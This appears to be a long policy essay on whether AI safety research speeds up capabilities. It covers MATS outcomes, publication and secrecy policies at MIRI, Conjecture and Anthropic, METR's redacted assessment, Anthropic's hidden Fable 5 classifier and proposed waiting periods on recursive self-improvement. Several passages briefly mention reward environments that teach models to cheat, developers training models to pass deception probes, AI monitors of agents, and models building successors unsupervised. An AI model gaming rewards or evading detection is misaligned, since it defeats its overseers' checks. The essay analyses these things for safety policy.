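There is good evidence that programmes like MATS change what people do. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents who had published said their work possibly or probably would not have existed without MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in early 2023, came to think that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem and that nobody was developing tests for it. He then founded Apollo Research to develop them, and says it would not exist without the programme. MATS also credits its fellows with helping to develop activation engineering, the family of techniques that includes activation additions.

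All of this concerns contributions to safety. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS, has the broadest data. In a 2023 survey, 60% of 329 respondents named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among the four main influences on their careers, and six people named MATS. But the team had looked for people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so the sample would have missed most people who trained at a safety programme and then left to build larger models. The author accepts that capacity-building can do harm, for example by empowering people who make the field worse, but judges that the benefits have been much larger.

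The programme's own scores do not help much either. Reviewers mark each research plan, and *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, compares the marks with later results. The marks' correlation with mentors' ratings was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive rounds, and their correlation with whether the fellow later published was close to zero. Nobody has therefore shown that a good plan leads to good research, let alone to research with fewer side effects. The plans could still have value, because a plan could help reduce risk in a way that neither ratings nor publications capture.

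No published study has tested whether mentors reduce capabilities externalities. The easiest way to start would be for mentors to log each time they changed, narrowed or stopped a project because of its possible effect on capabilities, noting what changed and why. If a hundred mentors made no entries in a year, either the projects were unusually safe or the mentors weren't checking. Programmes could also give outside reviewers the research plans and finished papers in random order, without saying which was which, and ask them to rate how much each would help capabilities researchers. If mentoring works as intended, reviewers should on average rate the papers as less helpful to capabilities researchers than the plans.

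The waiting list offers a natural comparison group for studying careers. In summer 2026 about 63 applicants narrowly missed an offer. Because applications predict later performance poorly, these people are probably similar to those who narrowly got in. MATS could follow both groups through public profiles, which would also solve the problem of unanswered surveys. If 5% of participants and 10% of the waiting list ended up in capabilities work, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is seven waiting lists of this size, or a little over two years at three rounds a year. The researchers would then have to follow both groups for several more years, because MATS finds it hard to judge a participant's impact until 3 to 12 months after the programme, and induction heads took four years to reach NVIDIA's largest model.

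## Deciding what to publish and to whom

Once a project has produced a result, the researchers and their employer have to decide who should learn about it. This decision is separate from the decision to do the work. A team that finds a way to make models admit their mistakes can use the method on its own models without telling anyone, describe it to five colleagues, or post it on the Internet. The team's own models become safer in every case, but each wider audience includes more people who could use the method for safety or for capabilities.

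Nobody can reverse the release of a result, because readers and web archives keep copies and anyone who remembers the main idea can rebuild it. A team that keeps a result private can still publish it later, so waiting is useful, but only if somebody uses the time to learn more about the result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result has a 95% chance of being harmless and worth one unit to safety researchers, and a 5% chance of speeding up capabilities enough to do 20 units of harm. Publishing it now has an expected value of 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, slightly worse than never publishing. Waiting six months would reduce the result's value to safety researchers by a fifth, because others would have less time to build on it. If colleagues who examine it privately during that time would catch 60% of the harmful cases, waiting raises the expected value to 0.76 − 0.4 = 0.36. If they would catch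 only 10%, waiting lowers it to 0.76 − 0.9 = −0.14, which is worse than publishing at once.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's procedure

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a way to decide what to publish and to whom in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its answers, step by step. Two capabilities papers, on H3 and Hyena, had recently cited mechanistic interpretability as a motivation.

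Hobbhahn and Chan favour publishing by default, except when the work helps capabilities more than alignment. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and they can't build on work they haven't seen. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend matching the audience to the result and describe four audiences, from smallest to largest.

1. A trusted circle receives a private document. The authors choose people who would benefit from it and keep it confidential, which usually leaves out newcomers.
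2. A specialist forum such as LessWrong is open to everyone, but probably has a higher share of readers who care about alignment than any other public outlet.
3. The preprint site arXiv is where academics expect to find a paper. Universities rarely count a blog post as research, however good it is.
4. A conference brings the most prestige and a wide, mixed readership, most of whom care more about capabilities than about alignment.

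The order is approximate because a forum post that spreads on social media can reach more people than a conference paper. The biggest step is from the trusted circle to the forum, since any company can read a public post. In 2023 a post on an obscure forum might have escaped notice, but a capabilities researcher can now ask an AI agent to search such forums for useful ideas.

The choice of audience depends on the type of result. Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights the riskiest, because they can greatly change how developers design or train models. Detection methods are less risky. An example is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity for signs of something such as deception. Further examples of a known finding, such as one more circuit, carry very little risk.

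Developers can train models to pass published detection methods, just as they can with published safety tests. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggest keeping some tests in reserve.

Researchers who are unsure what to publish, or to whom, should ask someone more senior, though the answer will depend on whom they ask. Most people working on a first project without a mentor shouldn't worry much, since such a project is very unlikely to do serious damage.

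### One result, three findings

Suppose a doctoral student is studying why a language model stops following its instructions during long conversations. She finds a group of attention heads that keeps the instructions available, and notices that the model starts to break its safety rules when these heads weaken.

- A probe on these heads gives a warning several replies before the model drops a rule.
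- A second model contains the same group of heads.
- A small change to training makes the heads form earlier, and the model then learns to use long texts with 30% less computation.

Under Hobbhahn and Chan's procedure, the second model can go to a conference because it is another example of a known finding. The probe probably can too, because it is a detection method. The change to training should stay in the trusted circle while she asks someone senior about it, ideally someone who knows what the large companies already do. Keeping the change secret achieves little if those companies have used it for a year.

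The size of each audience supports these choices. Suppose 200 safety researchers could use her work. A forum post might reach 150 of them, plus 100 capabilities researchers. A conference paper might reach the other 50, plus another 5,000 capabilities researchers, or 100 for each extra safety researcher. That wider audience does little harm if the paper describes the probe, but it is a reason not to publish the change to training there.

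Her findings are hard to separate, though. To explain why the probe works, she has to describe the heads, and a capabilities researcher who reads the description may well try to make the heads form earlier. If she leaves out the explanation, reviewers can't check it and users won't know when the probe is likely to fail. She could publish the probe with its measured error rates, send the explanation to the trusted circle, and set a date six months ahead to reconsider, because without a date nobody has much reason to do so.

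### What researchers think about secrecy

Hobbhahn and Chan also included statements from several researchers, who disagreed widely. Richard Ngo thought that publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was clearly good. He suspected that most objections came from a moral rule against helping capabilities rather than from an estimate of the effects.

Neel Nanda also favoured publishing, but he would first ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought tracing more indirect effects was too hard and would paralyse people. He wanted the field to grow, which meant recruiting academics who are excited about capabilities, so he considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard. He cared more about what people in the field admire, and would be sad if making models better became the way to earn respect.

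Stephen Casper argued that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing, because others may copy or misuse it. Nanda said much the same. This is good advice when the risk is visible from the start. The student in the example began with a safety question and found the cheaper training method by accident, so the advice would have applied only after she had found it. Casper added that many techniques for making networks easier to understand also make them perform worse, and that publishing these is especially worthwhile.

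In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares wanted some interpretability research to be kept private. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected the field to come across serious capability gains before it was good enough to matter for safety, and thought it would have to go private before finding them. He favoured a network across organisations whose members share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

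Lucius Bushnaq wanted such networks in place before any breakthrough. He thought that reliably aligning a model requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. He expected this understanding to bring very large capability gains. Researchers who reached it would need vetted colleagues and confidentiality agreements, whether legally binding or based on honour. Arranging these after the discovery would take time when they had the least to spare.

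Nanda and Bushnaq reached different conclusions, but both thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was not yet very good, and both expected its value for safety and for capabilities to rise together. A commenter on Soares's post passed on a reason to expect companies to become more interested in interpretability. Most advances in machine learning have come from trying changes to see what works, and this gets more expensive as models grow, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas.

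Bushnaq's proposal seems worthwhile even to someone who thinks Ngo is probably right, because setting up a network does not oblige anyone to hide ordinary results. Its weak point is the members' promise not to use what they learn. An engineer who reads about the student's training method in confidence can't forget it when designing the next model at work, and nobody could easily show where the idea came from.

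### Policies at MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has explained its publication policy in the most detail. The 2018 policy keeps results internal by default, with exceptions usually made for a specific expected benefit to safety. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) illustrates the uncertainty behind the policy. MIRI could not tell in advance whether its theories would resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but does not speed up calculations, or probability theory, which does not itself recognise pictures of cats but was central to discovering methods that do.

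The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences for capabilities they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew the discussion would stay private. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues before judging its safety. This argument for secrecy is unusual because it could hold even if every fear about capabilities were unfounded.

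By the end of 2020, Soares thought the research push behind the policy had "largely failed", according to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. MIRI has since worked mainly on policy and public communication. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions six new papers by its governance team for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee said the institute had adopted its closed-by-default stance "years ago" but did not say whether it still applied. If it does, it probably covers much less of MIRI's work than it used to.

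Conjecture expected its alignment work to turn up ways of making AI more capable. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Named groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret.

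Under Conjecture's rules, restricting access to a project is much easier than widening it. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator, Conjecture's chief executive, has to justify a refusal. A private project can be made public only if every member agrees, along with a strong majority of the trusted outsiders they consult. Deliberate leaks lead to dismissal, even for senior managers. Staff who are asked directly should admit that they are withholding something and explain why.

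The rules cover more than new methods. One of Conjecture's examples is revealing the company's interest in an existing technique for training networks faster, which would draw attention to the technique. But all five examples are about faster training, so the project leader and the coordinator have to judge less obvious cases, such as the student's probe. The policy is on Conjecture's website, but outsiders can't tell how the company applies it now. Ideally, even staff should not know how many secret projects exist unless they need to.

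Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up progress in AI. It publishes a great deal of safety research, including the circuit-tracing library. Because this policy sorts research by its purpose, it would not have held back the induction-heads paper. The company still withholds methods that could help its competitors, but it releases some figures on its progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer produces per day, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

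### Safety secrecy and commercial secrecy

A company that withholds a better training method may want to slow a dangerous race or to win it, and outsiders can't tell which from the missing paper alone.

Insiders sometimes reveal why a lab withholds research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. Current and former staff said this was to protect the company's competitive position. A six-month delay would also have been a reasonable safety measure, so without the staff's comments a reader could easily have taken it for one.

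Anthropic's dealings with the evaluator METR are harder to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test results, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

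METR could freely publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including the estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and the assessment discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

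That reason is equally consistent with both motives. If Anthropic's rivals learned how to automate more of their research, the race would speed up and Anthropic would lose part of its lead. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports the redactions alongside the company's plans to sell shares to the public. Trading began two weeks after METR published. A company about to sell shares has good commercial reasons to reveal how fast it is progressing and keep its methods secret, but a company worried only about the race might release the same information.

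A developer deciding what to withhold can ask whether the material would help a competitor. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible.

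Knowing how uncertain Anthropic was would not help a rival train a better model, so the safety case for omitting that uncertainty is weak, much weaker than the case for omitting the methods. By Conjecture's reasoning, news that a technique works can itself encourage others to try it, but Anthropic had already announced that AI was speeding up its research.

Another useful question is whether anyone without a stake in the company has seen the material. Casper's 2023 statement included a similar idea, that people who do risky work should have no claim on the profits. METR's agreement with Anthropic partly provides this kind of outside review. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they would not if Anthropic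 had published only its own summary.

They still have to trust METR's judgement, which mattered a great deal in this case. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Its estimate of how much faster benchmark scores were rising ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. Other researchers might have narrowed that range if they had been able to examine the evidence.

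The same evidence bears on safety decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis to check which of them is right.

People can also assume a safety motive where there is none. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a potential donor complained that the institute was hard to judge because it hid most of its work for fear of speeding up AI. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no complete list of its projects and budgets because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one, not because of this fear. When an organisation has a known secrecy policy, people may credit or blame it for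 caution even when it withholds information for other reasons.

### The costs of secrecy

Secret research gets less criticism. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that authors who expect to publish check their findings more carefully. Readers also find mistakes that the authors missed. When MIRI adopted its policy, it expected to lose useful feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. MIRI later said that its closed research had failed. Outside criticism might have exposed the problems sooner or made no difference, but outsiders cannot judge which because most of the work is still unpublished.

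Secrecy also leads people to repeat work. MIRI recognised that the longer it withheld a finding, the more likely someone else was to spend time discovering it independently. Withholding failures is an even bigger problem, because findings usually come out eventually but failures may never do so. If two teams each spend a year on the same hopeless method, the second year is wasted, and neither team has revealed anything that would help capabilities.

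Shared tools lose the most from being kept private. A commenter on Soares's post compared interpretability software to cars and guns, which improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily. This argument strongly supports releasing something like the circuit-tracing library, but only weakly supports releasing the student's training method, which works without thousands of users and would mostly improve capabilities.

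Withholding research is particularly hard on newcomers. An established researcher can skip a publication and still find work, but for someone without a reputation, publishing is the most obvious way to get noticed. Trusted circles usually exclude newcomers, who therefore miss the discussions in which others learn what the field already knows. Under Conjecture's policy, a junior employee on a secret project can tell others only that the project is secret, which leaves little to put on a job application. Secrecy hurts employers too. MIRI expected its policy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out working with them.

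Splitting a project can reduce this disadvantage. The student can build a public record by publishing the probe and the second model in a conference paper, even if the training method stays private. A senior member of the trusted circle could also vouch for the unpublished part without describing it. A supervisor or a mentor from a training programme can do this for people they already know, but someone working alone would first have to find a senior researcher willing to read the work in confidence.

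## Classifiers and company rules that separate the two kinds of research

A company that runs an AI model receives too many requests to spend hours on each, as a mentor or trusted colleague could, so it sorts them with classifiers, programs trained to assign each request to a category. A classifier usually has only the text of a conversation, which gives little indication of what the work is for. Companies are also starting to write rules about what their own staff may do with a new model. Anthropic did both in 2026. In June it limited the help that outsiders could get with building language models, and in November it limited its own use of its newest models.

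### The Fable 5 safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for three sensitive areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. The launch announcement listed only these three areas, but a fourth appeared in section 1.5 of the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's tests and safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post written the day after the release, reproduces the section in full.

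The extra safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM means large language model). Anthropic's examples were building the software pipelines that run pretraining, building the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic planned to make it less effective by altering the user's prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, or using steering vectors, which work much like activation additions.

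Anthropic said it added the safeguard because recent models had become able to accelerate their own development, and it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit also affects "the actors most willing to violate these terms", whom a ban does little to restrain. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The section does not explain why the change was hidden from users.

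Researchers were furious about the plan. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, calling it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calling it "shockingly hostile". Late on the day after the release, Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the limit. Users who asked for help with frontier training would now get Opus 4.8 and a notice saying so.

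### Safety research close to the boundary

The forum post's author asked friends in safety research whether the hidden safeguard would affect them, and almost none could tell, partly because the category had no clear boundary. For example, to test whether removing virology papers from the training data makes a model less useful to terrorists without harming its other abilities, a team has to train models from scratch. That requires a pretraining pipeline, which is the first item on Anthropic's list. Mechanistic interpretability and safety training after pretraining also use much of the same code as developing a new model.

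The other reason was that a weakened answer looked like an ordinary one. If Fable 5 wrote slow or clumsy training code, the team could not know whether the model could produce better code. Fable 5 might have weakened the code for the filtered model but not for the unfiltered one, since a classifier can treat two similar requests differently. The team could then conclude that filtering reduces capability more than it does, and a company might reject a good safeguard because of that result.

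Tests of the model itself would have been affected even more. Understanding AI reports a worry that academics would be unable to benchmark Fable 5. A test of how well it can do AI research, like the one by Owen and Bye, would have given too low a score for the ability that prompted the safeguard. A visible fallback prevents this mistake because testers can see that they are measuring Opus 4.8, but they still can't measure the stronger model without special access.

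According to a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the visible version came with "a much higher rate of false positives", which Anthropic hoped to reduce. Another user was moved to the weaker model while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answers were good, so little was lost in that case, but the user would not have detected the switch without the notice.

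Researchers are probably still better off with visible flags, even if there are more of them, because someone who sees a mistaken flag can complain or use another company's model. The day after the release, a Fable 5 user was downgraded, presumably by the biology classifier, for asking "What is protein?" By the time Understanding AI published its article, the same question got a normal answer. Users can't report mistaken flags that are hidden, and the forum post's author also feared that Anthropic could gradually widen a hidden category, because outsiders would notice only that the model seemed worse.

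### Few targets among millions of requests

Even an excellent classifier would make many of these mistakes, because very few users are building frontier models. Suppose a company receives ten million requests a day, 1,000 of them from rivals developing such models. These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Who sends the requests | Requests per day | Share flagged | Number flagged |
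|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals building frontier models | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Safety and academic researchers studying language models | 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,949,000 | 0.001% | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 0.03% | about 3,000 |

This classifier handles 99.98% of requests correctly, yet 70% of the requests it flags are legitimate, and nearly all of those are research. The share of flags that are correct is sb/(sb + f(1 − b)), where b is the share of requests that are true targets, s is the share of targets that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other requests that it wrongly flags. Here b is 0.0001, s is 0.9 and f is about 0.00021, which gives 0.3. For 90% of flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.00001, or one mistake per 100,000 legitimate requests.

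The hypothetical total matches Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic, so that estimate is equally consistent with a safeguard that mostly affects legitimate research and one that affects almost nobody except rivals. The figure of 0.1% of organisations is no more reassuring. If a company has 500,000 organisations as customers, 0.1% is 500, which could include a large part of the safety field.

A 4% flag rate would also feel much higher to the researchers. If flags fell at random, someone who sends 50 requests a day would have an 87% chance of at least one flag on any given day (1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 0.87). In practice the flags would cluster, so the team filtering virology papers might have nearly every request flagged while a team studying sycophancy had none.

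The company could set the classifier to flag only the clearest cases. If it caught 60% of the rivals' requests and flagged 0.5% of the researchers', it would flag 600 requests from rivals and 250 from researchers a day, so about 70% of its flags would be correct. It would also miss 400 of the rivals' requests instead of 100. In biology that might be unacceptable, because one good answer to the wrong person could contribute to a disaster. Building a frontier model takes a huge number of requests, so each extra answer adds very little, and the company can tolerate missing more of them.

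The company could also judge organisations by their overall pattern of requests. Out of 100 requests, a rival in this example would have about 90 flagged and a typical research group about four, so a human reviewer could concentrate on a short list. This would not help the data-filtering team, whose requests look like a rival's. The company could check such teams' identities in advance and exempt them, but someone would then have to decide which groups count as safety researchers, using the same kinds of evidence that funders and training programmes struggle with. A newcomer working alone would again be the hardest to vouch for.

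### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's second attempt at a boundary applies to its own staff. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November, he outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among its five principles.

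Amodei regards self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a future model might build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and that successor might do the same. To draw a line between them, he proposes a legal waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

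Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes in full the company's promise not to apply a new frontier model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Safety and security teams may use the model from the first day, according to the summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

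Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are now following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. Parekh adds that the first group came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models). These people know a great deal about how to make training safer, but they also know how to make models stronger. Because their new work is permitted during the wait, the meaning of "aimed at" matters more than it did before they moved.

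Two estimates suggest that the wait itself would cause only a short delay. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Even if all progress halted during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days, an offer so inadequate in his view that it leaves him nearly speechless. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and estimated that the 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In the same forecast, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

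Both estimates leave out what safety teams could do with the new model while capabilities teams wait. If a company trains a frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait gives the safety and security teams sole use of the best model about 16% of the time, and a 60-day wait about 67%. That access could outweigh the delay if the teams have experiments ready and enough computing power to run them, and if the work is actually safety research.

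### Two borderline projects

Suppose a safety team at Anthropic gets the new model on its first day and uses it to find and repair the company's reinforcement learning environments that reward cheating. The next model should then cheat less, but it should also be more capable, because it will have spent its training solving problems instead of learning to cheat on them.

A second team wants an AI monitor to check every action that the company's agents take. That would cost too much, so the team asks the new model to rewrite some code so that models run twice as fast. The speedup makes the monitor affordable, but it does the same for a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to produce an enormous number of attempts.

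Under Anthropic's promise, the decision depends on the purpose of the research. The repairs would probably be allowed. So would the faster code if managers considered the purpose of the monitor, but it would have to wait if they considered only the immediate task. Both teams can sincerely say they are working on safety, as the Jiminy Cricket team could when it sped up GPT-2.

Amodei's wording for the law instead restricts what people do with a model, whatever their reasons. During the wait, the model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Taken literally, this would stop both projects if the results went into the next model. The teams could avoid this by doing the work at once but keeping the repaired environments and the faster code out of the next model's training until the wait was over. That would be easy if the wait were 14 days, but a real sacrifice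 if it were 90.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published three weeks before Amodei's essay, proposes a rule that almost entirely avoids the question of purpose. A company could use a new model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after sending an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Both borderline projects would have to wait, because neither tests the new model.

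| Rule | What the decision depends on | Repairing environments | Faster code for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day promise | Purpose of the research | Probably allowed | Allowed if the monitor counts as the purpose |
| Amodei's wording for a law | Use in improving later frontier models | Allowed if the next model's training excludes the repairs | Allowed if the next model's training excludes the code |
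| annawang's proposal | Whether the work is safety testing | Must wait | Must wait |

The annawang version is much easier to check, since an auditor can look at who used the model and for what task without guessing at motives. It also hinders safety work more. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and Parekh notes that its own models did much of the finding. Under this proposal, the newest model could not help with such work until the wait was over. The only exception is an emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage, when the auditor could release one named version of the new model to deal with it.

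A stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, which annawang cites, would let only models trained at least nine months earlier carry out or assist AI research and development. If the rule covers safety research too, nobody has to separate the two kinds of work, but safety teams, like everyone else, have to wait nine months to use the newest models in their research.

### Definitions for a law

A law also has to specify whom it covers. On 10 June, the same day it gave up the hidden safeguard, Anthropic published a framework for mandatory safety testing. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). A regulator can check these numbers fairly easily. The thresholds would exempt a university group whatever it studied, while a classifier that judges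 requests by their subject can't make that exemption. But they don't help decide what a covered company's researchers may work on. The framework lists AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks, so lawmakers who adopted it would still need to define that kind of development.

Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development apart from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Both safety and capabilities research can fall on either side of this distinction. A system that designs and runs alignment experiments unsupervised for weeks could well need more safeguards than an engineer who uses a chatbot to help with a pretraining pipeline. Fable 5's classifier would have flagged the engineer, while Anthropic's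 14-day promise would have allowed the unsupervised system.

Regulators could also judge models instead of sorting the research behind them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes two ways of slowing AI that Amodei is open to. One is to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development, which would require deciding whether safety experiments count towards the limit. The other is to block the training or release of new models until their safeguards match their abilities. Amodei prefers this because it gives companies a reason to develop safer technology. It also removes the need to label each project, but it requires measuring both safety and capability. Metrics such as perplexity measure only capability, and safety is much harder to demonstrate.

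### Who draws the line

One argument for company rules is that AI models now speed up AI research, so a company that sells such a model to everyone speeds up developers with worse safeguards than its own. Companies can also act faster than legislators, who may take years, whereas Anthropic changed its safeguard in a day. Amodei also expects good practices to spread. He writes in the second essay that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it.

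Critics of the Fable 5 safeguard argue that a few people at one company should not decide who may do AI research. The forum post's author complains that AI research went overnight from a normal use of the model to a category alongside bioterrorism and cyberattacks. If Fable 5 does speed up research, withholding that help makes it harder for other companies, universities and open-source developers to catch up, which the author calls pulling up the ladder. Anthropic's consumer terms make this worse because their ban on competing products includes use "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". On a broad reading, that could cover most of the people whose work such screening is supposed to protect.

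The safety motive and the commercial one favor the same choice here, as they do with withheld papers. Amodei's account makes them even harder to separate. He thinks Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards better practices when it is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who believes this can regard protecting Anthropic's lead as a contribution to safety, though a rival would naturally see it as commercial.

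The two Anthropic rules also treat similar work differently. The June safeguard sorted requests by subject, so an outside team that filtered virology papers from training data risked getting less help. A team inside Anthropic could do the same work with a newer model from the first day, because the November promise sorts research by purpose. There is a reasonable argument for some difference, since Anthropic knows its own staff and can supervise them, but it is weaker for established outside groups whose identity and research Anthropic could check.

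The waiting period is less open to the charge of self-interest, because it holds Anthropic back. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of a lead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the choice of only 14 days to competition and investor pressure. Häggström thinks this is no excuse, since a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. The proposed law is also hard to see as an attempt to shut out smaller developers, because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and so give smaller ones a chance to catch up.

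Anthropic would still judge its own projects during the 14 days. It has given outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to what employees have, and they could monitor this boundary too. Anthropic could log every project that uses a new model during the wait, and the evaluators could check a year later which projects had improved the next model. The classifier would be even easier to audit. If reviewers with permission to read the conversations looked at 100 randomly chosen flags, they could easily tell whether 30% or 90% of them concerned frontier development, and Anthropic could publish the result without revealing how the classifier works.
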